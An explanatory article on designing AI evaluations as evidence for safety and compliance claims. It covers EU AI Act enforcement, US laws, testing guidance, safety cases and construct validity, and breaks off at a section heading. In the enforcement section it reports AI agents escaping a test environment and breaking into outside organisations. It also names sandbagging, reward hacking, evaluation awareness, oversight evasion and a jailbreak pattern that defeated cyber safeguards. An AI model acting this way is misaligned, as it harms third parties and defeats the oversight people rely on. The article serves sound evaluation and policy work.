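# How AI evaluations are designed as evidence for safety and compliance claims

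## What an AI evaluation is and who asks for its results

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model or system that yields a recorded result. Developers run evaluations to compare versions of a product and catch faults, and researchers run them to track progress in the field. Companies and regulators now also treat the results as evidence. For example, a company might cite test scores when it tells customers that its assistant keeps their data private, or when it tells a regulator that its newest model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. Such statements are *claims*, meaning that someone relies on them and that evidence could support or refute them.

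How far a score supports a claim depends on which tasks the testers chose, how they set up the model, who or what marked the answers, and whether the test resembled real use. Readers cannot learn these things from the score alone.

### Models, systems and benchmarks

A *model* is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A *system* is what people use, which consists of the model, its standing instructions, the databases and tools it can reach, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the screen or phone line through which people reach it. Suppose an online shop buys access to a developer's model, builds a customer-service assistant on it, and tells its customers that the assistant does not disclose other customers' personal data. This claim is about the system, and the developer may have tested the model at length without learning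 anything about the shop's customer database. The claim's truth probably depends more on whether the assistant can open every account, or only the account of the person who has logged in, than on any property of the model.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which testers apply to many models to compare them. Each question or task is called an *item*. Running a benchmark is one way to evaluate a system, but testers can also attack the system to find its weaknesses, or run an *uplift study*, an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without an AI system. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) treats the AI's help in such a study as an "intervention" whose effect the experimenters must measure, much as a medical trial measures the effect of a drug.

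*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" to mean the set of tasks and "testing run" to mean the wider exercise. It notes in a footnote that others often call the set of tasks a benchmark and the whole exercise an evaluation. Anyone comparing two test reports should therefore check which usage each one follows.

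### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The *construct* is the property that testers want to measure, such as cyber-attack ability, and *construct validity* is how well a score supports conclusions about it. Most constructs in safety testing are capabilities, propensities or the effectiveness of safeguards. A *capability* is what a model can do when someone sets it up to do its best, and a *propensity* is what it tends to do. *Safeguards* are protections against harmful use, such as refusal training, filters and monitors, and testers measure how well they withstand attacks.

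Suppose the shop runs one test of each kind. With the filters off, testers order the assistant to fetch another customer's address, and it finds the right one in 96 of 100 attempts. They then replay 1,000 ordinary customer conversations, and in 2 of them the assistant reveals, unprompted, a detail from someone else's order. Finally, they switch the filters back on and try to trick the assistant by posing as a spouse, a courier or a bank, and they obtain personal data in 9 of 200 attempts. The results are 96% for capability, 0.2% for propensity and 4.5% for safeguard failure. They do not conflict, even though they describe the same product. If the shop published only the 0.2%, the figure would be true, but readers would not learn how often deliberate attempts to obtain personal data succeeded.

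The kind of test has to fit the kind of claim. "This model cannot help with a cyber-attack" is a claim about capability. A low capability score is the easiest evidence for a developer to rely on, because safety then doesn't depend on a filter working. But a model tested with its refusal training still in place can score low because it refuses tasks it is able to do. Once a model has the capability, a claim of safety has to rest on its propensities or its safeguards, and evidence about those is harder to get. A test of 1,000 conversations will usually miss a tendency that appears once in 10,000, and a safeguard that withstood past attacks may still fail against new ones.

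### Results, assessments and compliance claims

"Nine disclosures in 200 attempts" is a result. In an assessment, people weigh several results alongside what they know about the system's use and reach a judgement, such as "the risk is acceptable". If the shop's assistant handles 50,000 ordinary conversations a month, a rate of 0.2% implies about 100 disclosures a month, provided that the test conversations resembled the real ones. The 4.5% rate can't be converted into a monthly figure because nobody knows how many impostors will try. The harm also depends on what the assistant discloses, such as a parcel's delivery date or a home address. Two people could therefore accept all three results and still disagree about whether to launch the assistant.

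A compliance claim states that a system, or a company's handling of it, meets the requirements of a law, a contract, a technical standard, or a policy the company has bound itself to. The shop makes one if it tells a data protection authority that its assistant satisfies the duty to keep customers' data secure. Such a claim needs evidence about how the assistant behaves and an argument that this behaviour meets the requirement. Test results can supply only the evidence about behaviour. Once a company makes a compliance claim, someone with legal authority can demand the evidence and punish a false statement.

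### What European law asks for

The European Union has the most detailed legal requirements for evaluation evidence. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. "Systemic risk" means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of large-scale cyber-attacks, incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over models, and threats to fundamental rights. The EU AI Act's *Recital 114*, an explanatory paragraph, emphasises testing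 before a model first goes on the market.

Article 55 does not specify what a good evaluation looks like. The Commission addresses this with a code of practice, which thirteen independent experts wrote with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed.

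Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its opening pages state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, a caveat that companies' announcements tend to omit. A signatory that follows every measure has a good argument that it complies, but it could still be found in breach.

Evaluation is one part of the procedure the Code requires. A signatory must gather information that does not depend on any one model, evaluate the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for, among other things, tests that failed to reveal all of the model's capabilities. In assessing risk, "the model" includes the most advanced versions, the same versions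 with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use, so a signatory cannot rely only on the safeguarded version released to the public.

### The Code's standard of rigour

For the full assessment before release, evaluations must show "high scientific and technical rigour", which Samwald and colleagues break down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. (Lighter checks during development need not meet the standard, and a separate rule governs *elicitation*, the work of drawing out the strongest relevant performance a model can give.)

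Internal validity concerns the test setting alone. Results should be as accurate there as science allows and free of methodological faults that could undermine them. The Code has a long list of ways to show this:

- using large enough samples, and measuring statistical significance and statistical power (the chance that a test of a given size detects a real effect);
- disclosing the parameters of the test environment and controlling for confounding variables;
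- keeping test data out of training, for instance by respecting canary strings, which are marker texts that test authors plant in their files so that developers can recognise and exclude them;
- repeating the evaluation under varied conditions, with stronger or weaker prompts and safeguards;
- reading the outputs and the step-by-step records of what the model did;
- guarding against bias in human marking, by hiding from the markers which model wrote an answer or by reporting how often they agree;
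- measuring or reducing the model's ability to evade oversight.

External validity concerns whether an evaluation's results hold outside the test setting. Testers should calibrate an evaluation well enough that its results can represent the model's behaviour elsewhere. The suggestions for doing this are few. A developer may document the test environment, how diverse it is, and how it differs from the real context.

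Reproducibility means that the same input data, computational techniques, code and conditions give consistent results, so that other people can check or improve on them. A developer can show it through peer review or by having an independent party repeat the evaluation. The developer can also securely give enough of the data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose AI models, or use publicly available interfaces, standards and tools.

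A result can have some of these three properties without the others, as the shop's figure of 9 disclosures in 200 attempts illustrates. If the person marking the transcripts missed four disclosures in which the assistant gave a street but no house number, the figure lacks internal validity. If all 200 attempts were in polite English, but real impostors write in many languages and persist for an hour, the count may be exact and still be a poor predictor of what will happen after launch. If the shop did not save the prompts, nobody can repeat the test, even if it was otherwise sound.

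This is a loose legal standard. The lists give examples of what a developer may do, but set no minimum sample size or required level of agreement between markers. The provisions on external validity are the weakest, because documenting how a test differs from reality does not reduce the difference. Construct validity is not among the three, at least by name. A team could measure the wrong property accurately and reproducibly, and would have to catch the mistake when assessing external validity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science avoids this gap by asking evaluators to define the construct, and to consider whether the test measures it, before they choose a benchmark.

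### Enforcement since August 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission, through the AI Office, can now request documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports.

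Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) says that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.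 Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had reportedly found them insufficient.

These cases raise the question of whether the Act covers testing before a model's release, which matters for every claim that rests on such tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's reach. Recital 114, which emphasizes evaluation before a model goes on the market, and the Code, which extends risk assessment to development before release, support the opposite reading. The two readings may be partly compatible, since a duty that begins when a model goes on sale could still oblige the provider to account for earlier tests. In that case, the exemption might shelter misconduct during testing of a model that never reaches the market.

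By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The same issue covers an open letter from three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which argues that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, including evaluation results. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can already demand access to a model's source code and weights (the trained numbers), and can make the provider switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. It still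 needs more people and tools to use these powers. Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, announced a call to expand the EU's evaluation capacity, which is meant to be operational by 2027.

### American state laws and the Federal Trade Commission

The two main American state laws on frontier AI rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks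 and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law will also require independent audits from 2028.

The California and New York laws let a regulator hold a developer to its own commitments, but neither has a counterpart to the Code's standard of rigour. If a developer promises in its framework to test for cyber-attack ability before every release, an official can ask for the record of that test.

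The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can ask similar questions without an AI statute. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices (Axios, October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*), which extends well beyond the large AI companies. The shop's promise about personal data is a statement to consumers, and if the shop's own tests contradicted that promise, they could become evidence against the shop.

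### Voluntary guidance for testers

Voluntary guidance gives developers and evaluators more practical help with running a sound test than the statutes do. The main text in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it on 30 January 2026 as an initial public draft, with comments open until 31 March, and the International Network's July guide still linked to that draft. NIST wrote it for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI. It covers three stages of an evaluation, which are defining the objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

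NIST's draft covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers to a fixed set of items. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective and recommends them mainly where time, expertise or money is short. Researchers at Princeton University commented that the draft concentrates on capability and should have a wider scope. They argued that accuracy is not enough as an objective and that reliability should be a separate one. For example, a shop's AI assistant that answers 99% of questions correctly on average may still give one customer two different answers to the same question.

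The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and later took its present name. Its guide builds on NIST's draft and is written for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its claims. One section covers setting objectives and selecting evaluations, and another covers designing the protocol, drawing out the model's capabilities, writing the code, running the test and debugging it. The guide has no full equivalent of NIST's last stage because interpreting results is outside its scope. It also leaves out building new tests, propensity evaluations, safeguard testing, uplift studies and most issues specific to AI agents.

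The guidance therefore does not explain everything the law demands. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science clearly covers only the capability test, and not the two of the shop's three tests that bear most directly on its promise to customers. Automation may widen this gap. The Network warns that automating scoring pushes evaluators towards properties that a machine can score easily, at the expense of the property they care about. This also affects officials who depend on the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* says that without well-designed evaluations, governments risk relying on "incomplete, misleading, or selectively reported information".

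### From claim to checked result

The guidance agrees that evaluators should settle what they are testing, and why, before they test it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which a team writes down and approves its experiments, and drafts its report, before it starts working with the model. After that, the team may have to repeat steps, because it can find a fault in the transcripts that requires changing the setup. For the shop's assistant, the whole process would be as follows.

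1. State the claim so that a test could refute it. "Does not disclose personal data" needs a named version of the assistant, a definition of personal data, and a rate of disclosure that would count as failure.
2. Choose tasks that stand for the construct, such as requests from impostors, from confused but genuine customers, and in every language the shop serves.
3. Set up the test. This includes the model's settings, the state of the safeguards, and the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model that let it carry out a task.
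4. Score the answers, by hand or with an *automated judge*, a language model that scores another model's outputs, and compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones.
5. Work out the uncertainty. Another 200 attempts would probably not produce exactly 9 disclosures again.
6. Check for distortion. The model may have met the test items in training (*contamination*), found a shortcut to a high score (*reward hacking*), recognised that it was under test (*evaluation awareness*), or deliberately underperformed (*sandbagging*).
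7. Compare the test with real use, including how long real conversations last and what an attacker stands to gain.
8. Record the result in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and name the changes that would make it out of date, such as a new model version or access to another database.
9. Give the record, and if possible the assistant itself, to someone outside the company who has no stake in the answer.

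## Turning a claim into something a test can support or refute

The shop's promise that its assistant "does not disclose personal data" is too vague to test. If a tester extracted a stranger's address after an hour of trying to trick the assistant, the shop could say it had only meant ordinary customers. If an ordinary customer saw someone else's delivery date, the shop could say that a date isn't personal data. To prevent this, the shop has to decide before testing which results would count against the promise.

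Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, proposes three questions for any claim about AI: what exactly is the claim, what was tested, and do the two match? The guide separates criteria, which testers can measure directly, from constructs, which they can't. Accuracy in arithmetic is a criterion, and a high score supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator. The same score is poor evidence that the model is intelligent, because intelligence is a construct. The shop's claim is much easier to test than "Our assistant respects your privacy" would be, because testers can count disclosures.

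### The parts of a testable claim

The shop has six things to decide.

| Part | What the promise leaves open | What the shop decides |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which version, with which settings and filters | The version it ships to customers, with filters on and access to the live order database |
| People | Ordinary customers, impostors or both | Logged-in customers asking about orders, deliveries or refunds |
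| Behaviour counted | What makes something a disclosure | Any conversation in which the assistant reveals another customer's name, contact details, address or order |
| Threshold | How many disclosures are too many | 1 in 1,000 conversations |
| Confidence | How sure the shop must be | 95% |
| Decision | What the shop does with the result | Launch, test further, or fix the assistant |

The claim then becomes that the shipped version reveals another customer's data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations of the defined kind, with 95% confidence. "95% confidence" means that an assistant that disclosed data at or above this limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

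The decision needs a rule for every possible result, including the unclear ones. Suppose the shop plans to replay 6,000 past conversations. By the usual arithmetic for rare events, its rule could be:

- Zero or one disclosure supports the claim, and the shop launches.
- Two to ten disclosures leave the claim undecided, and the shop holds the launch and runs a larger test.
- Eleven or more refute the claim, and the shop restricts the assistant's access to the database before testing again.

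The shop's earlier test of 1,000 conversations could not have supported this claim whatever the result, because an assistant exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 conversations without a disclosure.

The testable claim is weaker than the promise it replaces. At 50,000 conversations a month, a rate just under the limit would still mean almost 50 disclosures. If the shop keeps advertising that its assistant "does not disclose personal data", its evidence will not support that stronger claim. The new claim also does not cover impostors. The shop needs a separate claim for them, for example that a tester with 30 minutes and no inside information obtains personal data in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts.

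### Three types of claim and the tests they need

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) sorts the claims that outside evaluators usually test into three types: what a system can do under strong elicitation, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and how it compares with other systems. A test designed for one type of claim can give misleading evidence about another.

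For a capability claim, evaluators should give the system the best tools, harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. If the setup limits the model, the score understates the model's capability. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure", and it asks evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if performance was still rising when they stopped testing.

To test a claim about safeguards, evaluators have to decide who the attacker is and how much time, money and skill that person realistically has, then mount the strongest credible attack within those limits. OpenAI cites a test of its GPT-5.5 model in which experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They built a custom harness that carried the pattern from one turn of the conversation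 to the next. If they had only typed in one-off requests, they could have concluded at most that the safeguards resist simple prompting. A test can also overstate the danger, for example by giving a petty criminal the budget of a state.

In a comparison, evaluators hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed so that a difference in scores reflects a difference between the systems. Suppose the shop tries two models in the same plain setup, and model A resolves 70 of 100 test complaints while model B resolves 60. With tools tuned to each model, A resolves 80 and B resolves 92. The plain test compared the models fairly under shared conditions, but B's score of 60 was far below the most it could do.

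OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but its advice on elicitation mostly makes reassuring results harder to get, which counts in its favour. The larger limitation is that OpenAI leaves out propensity claims, saying in a footnote that they need more work. The shop's main claim is a propensity claim, because it concerns what the assistant tends to do with ordinary customers. Testing it requires conversations as close as possible to real ones, which neither an expert attack nor a specially tuned harness would provide.

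### One success and many failures

A single genuine success refutes the claim that a certain model cannot complete a multi-step network intrusion unaided, however many other attempts fail. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes such a success in April 2026. The Institute had built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

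The three successes count against the claim even though the other seven attempts failed. The failures do affect the severity of the risk, because an attacker would need a little over three attempts on average to succeed. For this reason, OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. The test conditions also limit what the successes prove. Testers had directed the model to attack and given it network access, so whether it worked "unaided" depends on how the claim defines the word. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

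Suppose all ten attempts had failed. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, so the result would not rule out a real ability. An attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. More test attempts would reduce this statistical uncertainty, but they would only show what the model does with the same harness and token limit. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The Institute allowed up to 100 million of them per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

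A failure can also have a cause unrelated to the ability in question. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Claude Mythos had completed Cooling Tower by an update on 13 May. That run may have used a newer version of the model, in which case the April result still holds for the April version. A claim about "Claude Mythos" that named no version would have been out of date within weeks.

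Developers can make a claim of inability more convincing by testing a task easier than the dangerous one. If a model can't find a simple weakness planted in a program, it probably can't break into a power station's computers. This reasoning holds only if any model that could do the dangerous task could also do the easier one, which the developer has to argue for separately.

### The assurance case

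An *assurance case* sets out such reasoning in full, as a structured argument that links a top-level claim through sub-claims to evidence. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Aviation, rail and other industries later adopted it.

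Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. The argument is the rule that connects the two. Most cases also list assumptions, which the authors accept without proof, and counter-evidence, meaning reasons why the evidence might not support the claim. (Specialists call these reasons "defeaters".)

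A small assurance case for the shop could look like this:

- Claim: the shipped version reveals another customer's data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations.
- Argument: the replayed conversations resemble future ones, so a low rate in the replay indicates a low rate after launch.
  - Sub-claim: the rate in the replay was below the limit. Evidence: the markers found 1 disclosure in 6,000 conversations.
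  - Sub-claim: the markers notice disclosures. Evidence: the shop hid 50 faked disclosures among the transcripts, and the markers caught all 50.
- Assumption: nobody gives the assistant access to more data after the test.
- Counter-evidence: the customers in the replayed conversations were writing to human staff, and people may write differently to a machine. The shop has no answer yet, so it plans a limited trial.

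A data protection official could accept both pieces of evidence and still reject the argument, and the layout shows where the disagreement lies.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through a much larger example, for the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. They break the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, the model helps someone with no technical training find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They replace the real attack with test tasks and set a pass mark based on how non-experts and apprentices score without the model. The last part of the case examines the test itself, including whether evaluators tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities and whether the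 model underperformed on purpose. They list as counter-evidence that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on.

Confidence in a conclusion falls quickly as the chain of reasoning behind it gets longer. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated that 95% confidence in a fragment of this cyber case with only seven components would require 99.3% confidence in each component. If the components are independent and all of them must hold, their probabilities multiply, and 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole fragment would drop to about 70%. Separate lines of argument for the same claim could raise the figure, since the claim would still have support if one of them failed.

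The shop's "95% confidence" therefore accounts for chance in which conversations the shop replayed, but not for careless markers or for customers who behave differently after launch.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on models' inability to cause harm, and that developers would need a different argument once models became capable enough. The Mythos result suggests that at least some models have reached that point for cyber-attacks.

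### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
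- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might justify all three where the danger is a person misusing the model. Evaluators can consult experts who know how attackers work, and can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They are much more pessimistic where the danger is a model acting on its own. Such a model might cause harm in a way that no human has thought of, and might not need the skills that the test tasks measure.

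Predictions about future models need further assumptions. A developer that plans to stop when warning signs appear assumes that these signs will come before the dangerous ability, and that the gap will be long enough to notice. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting the size of this gap, or even whether there will be one.

Barnett and Thiergart say regulators could halt development if a developer's justifications are inadequate, but they also say that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions well. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore have to stop much frontier development immediately. Readers who believe the risks are catastrophic may think this is right, while others will see a standard that no developer could meet. Regulators could still require developers to declare their assumptions without halting development. Barnett and Thiergart would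 keep running evaluations with unjustified assumptions, provided that nobody used the results to argue that a system is safe.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) offer a more graduated response, the "Validity Case", in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They designed it for AI systems that make claims about people, in areas such as hiring and health care. They imagine an employer whose model predicts which applicants will stay for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. They identify three claims in this example: that the model can predict who will stay, that a low score shows poor diligence, and that rejecting low scorers will improve recruitment. Accurate predictions for past employees support only the first claim, and may not support even that for applicants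 unlike those the firm used to hire.

The institution that relies on the system would have to explain what its claim means, why its data support that meaning, what could undermine the inference, and why the evidence applies to the people the system is used on. It would also have to say who answers challenges and what would trigger a new review. An assessor then reaches one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or hold off on using the system. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may use the system only for that purpose. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must stop relying on the system and reconsider past decisions. In the hiring example, the employer would have to drop the judgement of character, and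 could not reject anyone automatically until it had better evidence.

The shop could use this scheme even though its claim is about a product. Testing found 1 disclosure in 6,000 English conversations and covered no other languages, so the shop could launch in English only. The Validity Case is still a proposal, and Mukundan and colleagues say that whether it improves decisions has yet to be tested.

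### Whether structure gives weak evidence false authority

An orderly diagram can make a poor argument look thorough, as part of the cyber template from Goemans and colleagues shows. One of its sub-claims is that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". The evidence offered is that the developer will monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if they appear, and have an emergency plan. This evidence supports a different claim, that the developer will notice and respond to novel attacks, and all of it could be true of a model that enables them. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to this sub-claim, without an argument connecting the two. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could outpace the monitoring and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

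In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt objects more broadly that researchers who have to write a case for safety will start looking for reasons the model is safe. Greenblatt also argues that the company will want a flattering case and will probably release the model even if the case is bad. Greenblatt would rather companies publish risk reports that gather the best evidence on both sides, with comments from outside experts who have no financial stake.

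The usual counterargument is that developers should bear the burden of proof, because evidence about AI risk is sparse and companies can avoid looking for more. If developers must argue for safety, missing evidence counts against release, whereas in a risk report it may look like an absence of danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but doubts that a weak safety case would lead anyone to take strong action.

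Feakins and colleagues accept much of this criticism and apply it to safety cases that developers write at the end of development. Safety engineers have long complained of "paper safety", in which a case merely justifies a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues propose collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's life, from design decisions to retirement. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of choices engineers made during development, and that testing is only one step in the argument. Collecting evidence this way would make a case harder to improvise just before launch, but the company would still be writing it. Barrett and colleagues address that weakness by recommending outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws.

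The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Greenblatt would allow a safety case inside a risk report, as long as the report also includes criticism of it. The objection is hardest to answer when the same company writes the case, judges it and profits from the launch, whichever format it uses.

### Why the threshold comes before the test

In the shop's test, 9 of 200 impostor attempts led to a disclosure, a rate of 4.5%. A manager who chooses a limit after seeing this figure may find 5% reasonable. Even if the limit was already set at 2%, the manager can look for disclosures to exclude. Perhaps three revealed only a delivery date, and in two others the tester was unrealistically persistent. Excluding those five leaves 4 in 200, or exactly 2%. Each exclusion might be defensible, but nobody would have looked for them if the first count had been 3.

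The shop therefore has to set the threshold, the definition of a disclosure and the grounds for exclusion before anyone sees a result. It also needs a rule for extending the test, because every extra look at the data is another chance to pass by luck. If the test turns out to be faulty, the shop can correct it but should record the change and report the result under both versions.

The EU's Code of Practice applies the same principle to frontier models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must compare their risk estimates with measurable tiers defined beforehand, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance as a release approaches. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) adds that developers must explain how these tiers guide their decisions. But developers choose the tiers themselves, so the tiers may still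 be lenient, although outsiders who can see them have something specific to criticise.

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether its GPT-4o model could change people's political opinions. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had registered its risk thresholds beforehand. The voice version was low risk, the text version "marginally" crossed into medium, and OpenAI rated the model medium for persuasion overall. Without a registered threshold, OpenAI could easily have rounded such a narrow crossing down to low.

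Some thresholds are hard to express as numbers. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative one, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical limit on harm from frontier AI. A figure such as "less than a 1% chance of a billion dollars in damage" would imply more precision than the evidence supports. A developer can still fix a threshold in advance by setting a numerical pass mark for the test tasks and arguing in words that a model below it poses an acceptable risk. The usefulness of the pass mark then depends on the quality of the tasks.

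## Choosing tasks that stand for the property claimed

The tasks in a test stand in for a property that testers usually cannot observe directly, and a poor choice of tasks can spoil an otherwise sound test. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot carry out cyber-attacks, and cites a low score on a 500-question multiple-choice quiz about computer security. The model might fail the quiz because it doesn't know the names of attack techniques, yet still break into a network by trial and error. Another model might pass the quiz but be unable to attack anything. The quiz has low construct validity, meaning that its score is weak evidence of whether a model can carry out cyber-attacks.

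### From phenomenon to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain of four parts. The phenomenon, or construct, is the property of interest. The task is what the model has to do, the metric is the rule that turns its answers into a score, and the claim is what the designers conclude from the score.

One example is GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics that is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models answer word problems, and their score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve grade-school problems, but weaker evidence that it can reason logically in general, because the problems also test reading and arithmetic and cover only one kind of reasoning.

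Psychologists developed several checks on such a chain, since they too study properties that nobody can measure directly, such as personality. Applied to the security quiz, the main ones are:

- Content validity, which is whether the tasks cover every important part of the property. A quiz that asks only about websites leaves out attacks on corporate networks.
- Predictive validity, which is how well scores forecast performance elsewhere. The quiz has it if models that score higher also get further in a simulated intrusion, such as the AI Security Institute's 32-step one.
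- Convergent validity, which is whether scores agree with other tests of the same property. Models that do well on the quiz should do well on other tests of cyber-attack ability.
- Discriminant validity, which is whether scores agree less with tests of different properties. If the quiz ranks models almost exactly as a medical exam does, it probably measures general knowledge.

An expert can judge content validity by reading the items. The other three kinds of validity require scores from many models on more than one test, so a designer with a single new benchmark often can't check them.

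### A review of 445 benchmarks

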